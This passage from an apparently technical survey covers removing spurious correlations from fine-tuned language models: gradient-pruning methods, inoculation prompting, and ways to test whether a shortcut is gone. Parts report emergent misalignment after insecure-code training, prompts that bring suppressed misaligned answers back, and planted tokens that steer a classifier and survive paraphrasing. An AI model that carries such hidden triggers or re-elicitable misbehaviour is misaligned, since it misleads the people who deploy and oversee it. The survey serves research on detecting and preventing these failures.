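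These differences probably explain the conflict. Suppose a task pushes the weights along four directions with an average strength of 2 each, and a shortcut pushes along a fifth with strength 5 in each example that contains it. The shortcut's average strength is 5 if every example contains it, which ranks it first, but only 1 if a fifth of them do, which ranks it last. The order reflects how strong and consistent a signal is, whether or not it is spurious.

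One of Sun and Troitskii's tests supports this explanation. They added a marker to every negative film review and no positive ones, which made the shortcut perfectly reliable in training. On a balanced test set, the fine-tuned model got 51% right. Deleting weak components no longer separated the shortcut from the task. The gap closed only as the model returned to its original state, in which it got 88% right.

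Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that some of the improvement on the other datasets may come from the same partial return to the original model. The weight changes were spread so widely that deleting 80% of the components removed much of what the model had learned. Shrinking the whole weight change by the same amount would be a useful control.

Nobody has run both methods on the same data. Sun and Troitskii also found no removable tail in models trained with LoRA, so GRASP's usual setting may not separate weak shortcuts from the task at either end. Someone who used GRASP on a toxicity classifier could therefore block the detection of insults and leave the identity-word shortcut in place. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the strongest directions before deciding whether to remove them, which is sensible, but a person still has to recognise the unwanted attribute.

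### Naming the trait in the training prompt

Inoculation prompting changes only the training prompts and keeps the answers and training algorithm the same. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every insecure-code example and left it out at test time. The model still learned to write insecure code, but the broad misalignment almost disappeared. In a simpler test, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after training but still often used capitals.

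Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the trait less surprising. If a model assigns a malicious style a probability of 1% without the instruction and 80% with it, the instruction lowers its loss on the style from 4.6 to 0.22, which leaves little for training to change. GRASP's third assumption, that a surprising persona produces a large gradient, relies on the same idea. Tan and colleagues suggest that the educational requests in Betley and colleagues' control also worked as an inoculation.

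A second team developed the method at the same time and tested it on a planted correlation. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Llama 3 8B to score the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They selected the training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and the others 0 to 2. In the test data, reviews mentioning ambiance had the lower scores. The training prompts listed each review's topics, which made the shortcut easy to learn.

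The inoculation was a sentence such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The best of six versions recovered most of the accuracy lost to the planted correlation. Even the worst version did substantially better than ordinary training followed by a cautionary instruction at test time. Sentences that named the wrong attribute, such as food or shoe size, did much worse than the correct ones, so the benefit didn't come merely from changing the prompt. Inoculation also worked when food was the misleading topic and the prompts did not list topics. Each result on the ambiance data averages at least ten training runs.

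Wichers and colleagues propose a simple formula for how much of a trait the model will learn:

$$\text{change in trait} = k\,(\text{level in the data} - \text{level the prompt already produces}),$$

where $k$ measures how well the training carries over to ordinary prompts and was usually close to 1 in their toy experiments. If the data show a trait at 90 on a 100-point scale and the instruction alone produces 80, training adds about 10 points. In the restaurant test, the correlation between how strongly an instruction produced the shortcut before training and how well it prevented the shortcut afterwards was 0.90. Practitioners can therefore compare candidate instructions without a training run for each. The correlation was weaker in their other settings, at 0.57 to 0.69.

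The formula also predicts that inoculating a model against one trait can keep it from learning another trait that the same prompt elicits. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on answers that were both empathetic and playful, and tried to inoculate it against playfulness. The model also learned little empathy, because asking for a playful answer makes the answer more empathetic too. Small changes in wording can also matter. In a test on excessive agreement with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

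Unlike GRASP, inoculation requires someone to know the unwanted trait in advance and describe it. It also tends to attach the trait to certain prompts instead of removing it. When a test prompt told the restaurant model to rely on ambiance, it did so more than an ordinarily trained model. Dubiński and colleagues found that models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" instruction gave misaligned answers after harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original model and models trained on secure code did not. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation, though its evidence is only correlational. Prompts brought back the suppressed behaviour more strongly when they put the model into internal states similar to those during training.

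Training a model on answers it generated itself reduces the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, then repeated the inoculation instruction after training. The model gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of questions when the training answers came from another model, and to 11.6% when they were its own. After training on its own answers, harmless variants of the instruction no longer produced any misalignment.

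The same tests are missing for GRASP. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversations, and it gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate was 25.0% when they asked for answers in a code template. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used the standard questions for the insecure-code experiment, so GRASP's 0.0% misalignment rate doesn't rule out misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data.

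## Checking that the correlation is gone

Dubiński and colleagues' results show that a correction can look successful on one test and fail on another, so it is best to run several tests, starting with those that take the fewest resources.

### Average and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy mostly reflects the examples that follow the correlation. Suppose a team fine-tunes the invented forum's classifier again and tests both versions on 1,000 new comments.

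| Group | Comments | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, with the word | 156 | 117 (75%) | 148 (95%) |
| Harmless, without the word | 536 | 477 (89%) | 525 (98%) |
| Toxic, without the word | 64 | 48 (75%) | 45 (70%) |
| Harmless, with the word | 244 | 195 (80%) | 171 (70%) |
| All | 1,000 | 837 (83.7%) | 889 (88.9%) |

Average accuracy rises by 5.2 points, but the new version wrongly flags 73 harmless comments that contain the word, up from 49. The first two groups follow the correlation and make up 69% of the comments, so their gains outweigh the losses in the average. The problem is visible in worst-group accuracy, which falls from 75.0% to 70.1%.

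The two measures can differ much more than this. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) trained an image classifier to tell cats from dogs on data with four planted shortcuts, such as a coloured border. The classifier got 99.2% of ordinary test images right but none in the worst group.

Worst-group accuracy has its own weaknesses. The groups that matter are often small, which makes their accuracy uncertain. With 64 comments, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 11 points. A group can also be hard to classify for reasons other than the spurious correlation. For example, harmless comments with the identity word are harder because more of them contain insults. Finally, the measure covers only recorded attributes, and recording more of them makes each group smaller. Five yes-or-no attributes and two labels make 64 groups, or about 16 comments per group in this test.

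### Changing only the attribute

A more direct test is to edit the attribute in a set of texts, measure the effect on the model's output, and compare it with the effect on the label. The size of the change on each text matters as well as the average, because increases on some texts can cancel decreases on others.

Counting changed predictions can miss a shortcut when the model uses several. If eight shortcuts each add 1 to the log-odds of a label, reversing one lowers the total from 8 to 6, which doesn't change the prediction. When Alavi planted eight shortcuts in images, a test that counted changed predictions found none of them in three of five training runs. Measuring the change in log-odds found all eight.

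For models that write answers, *Walk the Talk?* (2025) replaces or removes a concept in a question and estimates how the distribution of answers shifts. It then checks how often the model's explanations name that concept as an influence. A model may leave out a concept that changed its answer, so asking for its reasons isn't a substitute for editing the question and measuring the shift.

### Reversing the correlation

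Edited texts can be unnatural, so the next test uses ordinary texts in which the correlation is absent or reversed. Suppose one model is right on 90% of texts where the attribute points to the correct label and 60% of the others. A second model is right on 80% of both kinds. A third model, which the team has over-corrected, is right on 70% of the first kind and 85% of the second.

| Model | Attribute points to the correct label in 90% of texts | 50% | 10% |
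|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the attribute | 87% | 75% | 63% |
| Ignores it | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Over-corrected | 71.5% | 77.5% | 83.5% |

A team that tested only on reversed data would choose the third model, which treats the attribute as evidence for the wrong label. Testing at all three levels avoids this mistake if the texts are about equally difficult.

### Independently written contrast sets

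These tests check for attributes that someone has already named. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that avoiding a known shortcut doesn't show that a model uses meaningful features.

Contrast sets help check that a correlation is gone because they change the meaningful features. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that a dataset's creators edit test examples by hand in small ways that usually change the correct answer. In a sentence about an astronaut's career, for example, changing "once she was picked" to "before she was picked" reverses the order of two events. A model that relies on features the editor left unchanged will repeat its old answer. For many datasets, making about 1,000 edited examples took roughly a week of one person's work.

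The strictest score, consistency, is the share of sets in which the model gets every version right. If a model had an independent 80% chance of getting each of four versions right, its consistency would be only 41%. Across ten datasets, models from 2020 performed up to 25% worse on the edited examples than on the originals.

The editors who wrote the contrast sets worked without a model in the loop so that the examples wouldn't target one model's quirks, but they still chose which features to change. Gardner and colleagues therefore say contrast sets can show that a model is wrong near a test example, but can't confirm that it is right.

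### Benchmarks with known effects

The second test compares an attribute's effect on the model's output with its effect on the label. Practitioners usually have to estimate the effect on the label, but *CEBaB* (Abraham et al., 2022) is a benchmark that measures it using people's ratings. Crowd workers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews to make one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five people labelled the aspects in each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended change.

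The table shows how much the rating rises when an aspect goes from negative to positive, according to people and according to a BERT model fine-tuned on the reviews.

| Aspect | People's rating | BERT's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT captured the real effects. That seems right for food and noise, but BERT's response to service was 45% too large. Part of the difference may come from averaging over different sets of reviews.

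CEBaB was used mainly to test methods that estimate an attribute's effect on a model without edited texts. A simple baseline, matching, finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the model's outputs for the two reviews. Of six published methods, only two did as well as this baseline on any of three measures of error, so matching is worth trying before anything more elaborate.

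LIBERTy, the 2026 benchmark by Toker and colleagues, extends the idea to texts of 300 to 350 words: interviews with nurses, posts about symptoms and personal statements from job applicants. GPT-4o writes each text from a list of properties, a persona and a template. The counterfactual version keeps the persona and template.

Earlier work on CEBaB found that counterfactuals written by a language model gave better estimates than matching. But on LIBERTy, the best matching method ordered pairs of effects correctly 74% of the time, while generated counterfactuals did so 49% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Matching has an advantage on LIBERTy because GPT-4o wrote both the reference texts and the texts available for matching. Generated counterfactuals had a similar advantage on CEBaB because they resemble the human edits used as the reference.

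### Planting a correlation and varying its strength

A team that plants a correlation knows which shortcut to test for. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reuses CEBaB in this way, with the same link between ambiance and sentiment as in Wichers and colleagues' restaurant reviews. It sets aside 4,279 test examples that break the link.

Shuieh and colleagues varied the strength of the correlation in the data used to fine-tune Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO. KTO is a preference method that learns from answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs of answers. With nine datasets and two levels of contamination, they trained 162 models in total. The table gives average accuracy across the three model sizes as the affected share of the data rises from 10% to 90%.

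| Task and planted pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct solutions contain a certain word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths: all answers between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions on a passage: correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions on a passage: answer always late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
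| Questions on a passage: correct response is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are relatively robust in maths, while supervised fine-tuning does better on questions about passages. But the training settings were not comparable, because supervised fine-tuning used three passes through the data and a learning rate four to seven times as high, while DPO and KTO used one pass. The models trained with DPO and KTO may have changed less simply because they were trained less. Testing the original models, and versions trained on clean data, would help separate these explanations. Counting the needless dates in the answers would also show whether the models learned that pattern.

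Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA Users Beware* that one planted token per text can be enough to control a classifier. They added a date at a random position to every training text of one class, then to all 25,000 test texts. The date therefore correlated perfectly with the class in training. A classifier trained without planted dates put 56% of the test texts in class 0. That share was 98.7% when the date had accompanied class 0 in training, and 2.0% when it had accompanied class 1.

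Mateos Salles and colleagues also planted dates in only half of the texts of one class, with the dates making up a tenth of the tokens. They then measured how much accuracy rose when test reviews had dates in the same pattern. For a 22-million-parameter model, it rose 20.1 points with LoRA of rank 1, which lets each weight matrix change along only one direction, and 7.0 points with rank 64. For Llama 3 8B, it rose about one point at every rank. They conclude that a higher rank makes models more robust to heavy contamination, although it made a small model more vulnerable when only one token was planted.

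The small rise for Llama is weak evidence of robustness. In this test the dates always indicate the correct class, so relying on them can only correct errors. A model that classifies 95% of clean reviews correctly would gain only 1.25 points in average accuracy over the two classes by always relying on the date in half of the positive reviews. Putting the dates in negative reviews would distinguish a robust model from one that always relies on them.

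Larger models aren't necessarily protected either. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model showed a rise of 12.3 points. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) fine-tuned models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters to recall facts about people and to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. Stronger spurious correlations made the models worse at both tasks, including the larger ones. Training examples that break the correlation may matter more than size. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that BERT-like models owed their robustness to a small number of such examples. When these were scarce, the models did as poorly as models without pretraining.

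Cleaning the texts may not remove a planted token. In Mateos Salles and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing cut the success rate of manipulation from 50.1% to 18.8%, but names such as "Amazon" and "Tokyo" often survived. In the eight settings where more than 75% of the tokens survived, manipulation succeeded 62% to 85% of the time. The number of suspect tokens left after cleaning is therefore worth checking.

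### When the same rewriter wrote the training and test texts

If GPT-4o edits both the training and the test texts, a model can do well on the test by recognising GPT-4o's phrasing, much as BERT could often recognise Kaushik and colleagues' human revisions. One warning sign is that the model improves a lot on test texts edited by GPT-4o but only a little on texts from other writers. Another is that a classifier can easily separate edited texts from originals.

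The model should be tested on texts written by people or by an unrelated model, and on natural examples that break the correlation. All versions of a text should also stay on the same side of the split between training and test data, as in CEBaB (Abraham et al.). Otherwise the model may do well on a test text because it saw another version in training.

### When the judge shares the bias

A language model used as a judge may prefer the same attributes as the model it is judging. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tests for a related bias, where judges favour models trained on data the judges generated. Signs of bias are that the ranking changes with the judge's model family, or that the judge disagrees with people more often when the attribute is present.

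A model that classifies ordinary texts accurately may still judge edited ones poorly. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues found that judges fine-tuned on the dataset generally classified it best. But on edited texts, they were the worst match to people's judgements nearly twice as often as they were the best. Judges usually overcounted successful label changes in film reviews and undercounted them in news articles, so no single correction would fix both. A team should choose a judge from another model family and have people rate a sample of texts with and without the attribute, separately for each task. Where an exact rule can check the answer, as in maths, no judge is needed.

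### When another attribute takes over

Removing one shortcut can make errors from another more visible. Suppose a classifier gives a toxic comment +2 log-odds for an insult, +3 for an identity word and −4 for lacking the capital letters common in toxic training comments. The total is +1, so the classifier flags the comment. Once the identity word stops counting, the total falls to −2 and the classifier misses the comment, although its reliance on capital letters hasn't changed.

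Alavi found this pattern in photographs of birds with two planted shortcuts, the background and a watermark.

| Shortcuts removed in training | Only the watermark misleads | Only the background misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

If a group's accuracy falls after the correction even though worst-group accuracy improves, this suggests that a second spurious attribute is affecting the model. The model may now rely more on that attribute, or it may only have lost the accuracy it gained from using the first. A team can tell which by measuring both attributes' effects on the model before and after the correction. It can then correct the second attribute and search again for other candidate attributes.

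Correcting many attributes at once may be simpler. In Alavi's one experiment with text, training on all 12 types of rewrite raised accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 64.7%, compared with at most 62.8% for selected types. But the edited examples must match their labels. When 5% of the edited bird photographs showed the wrong kind of bird, removing only the background shortcut gave a worst-group accuracy of 63.4% instead of 93.4%. A poor result is therefore a reason to inspect the edits before abandoning the method.

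### When the model ignores something that matters

A model can also respond too little to an attribute that affects the correct answer. Toker and colleagues altered one property of an invented applicant and measured the change in predictions of the applicant's quality by adding up the absolute changes in probability across the possible labels. They then compared this total with the true effect in their simulated world.

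| Property | True effect | DeBERTa, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5 1.5B, fine-tuned | GPT-4o, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Gender | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Age | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Both fine-tuned models responded too weakly to age even without debiasing, so a team should measure the response to age both before and after a correction. GPT-4o wasn't trained on the simulated world, so its low scores aren't errors in the same sense. Toker and colleagues think they probably reflect efforts to reduce bias during post-training. Absolute changes also don't show direction, so a matching score doesn't prove that the model responds in the right direction.

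How a model should respond to an edit depends on what the edit changes. In this simulation, gender affects an applicant's quality only through properties such as education and work experience, and the edited statements change those properties too. A model that didn't respond to these edits would be ignoring qualifications. To test for prejudice, a team should change the stated gender and keep the qualifications fixed.

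When the attribute changes, an over-corrected model's predictions change less than the correct label does. The model can also make errors on texts where the attribute is the main clue, such as an ambiguous film review that ends with "8/10". To fix this, developers can weaken the penalty or set its target to the attribute's measured effect on the label, and add examples in which changing the attribute changes the correct label.
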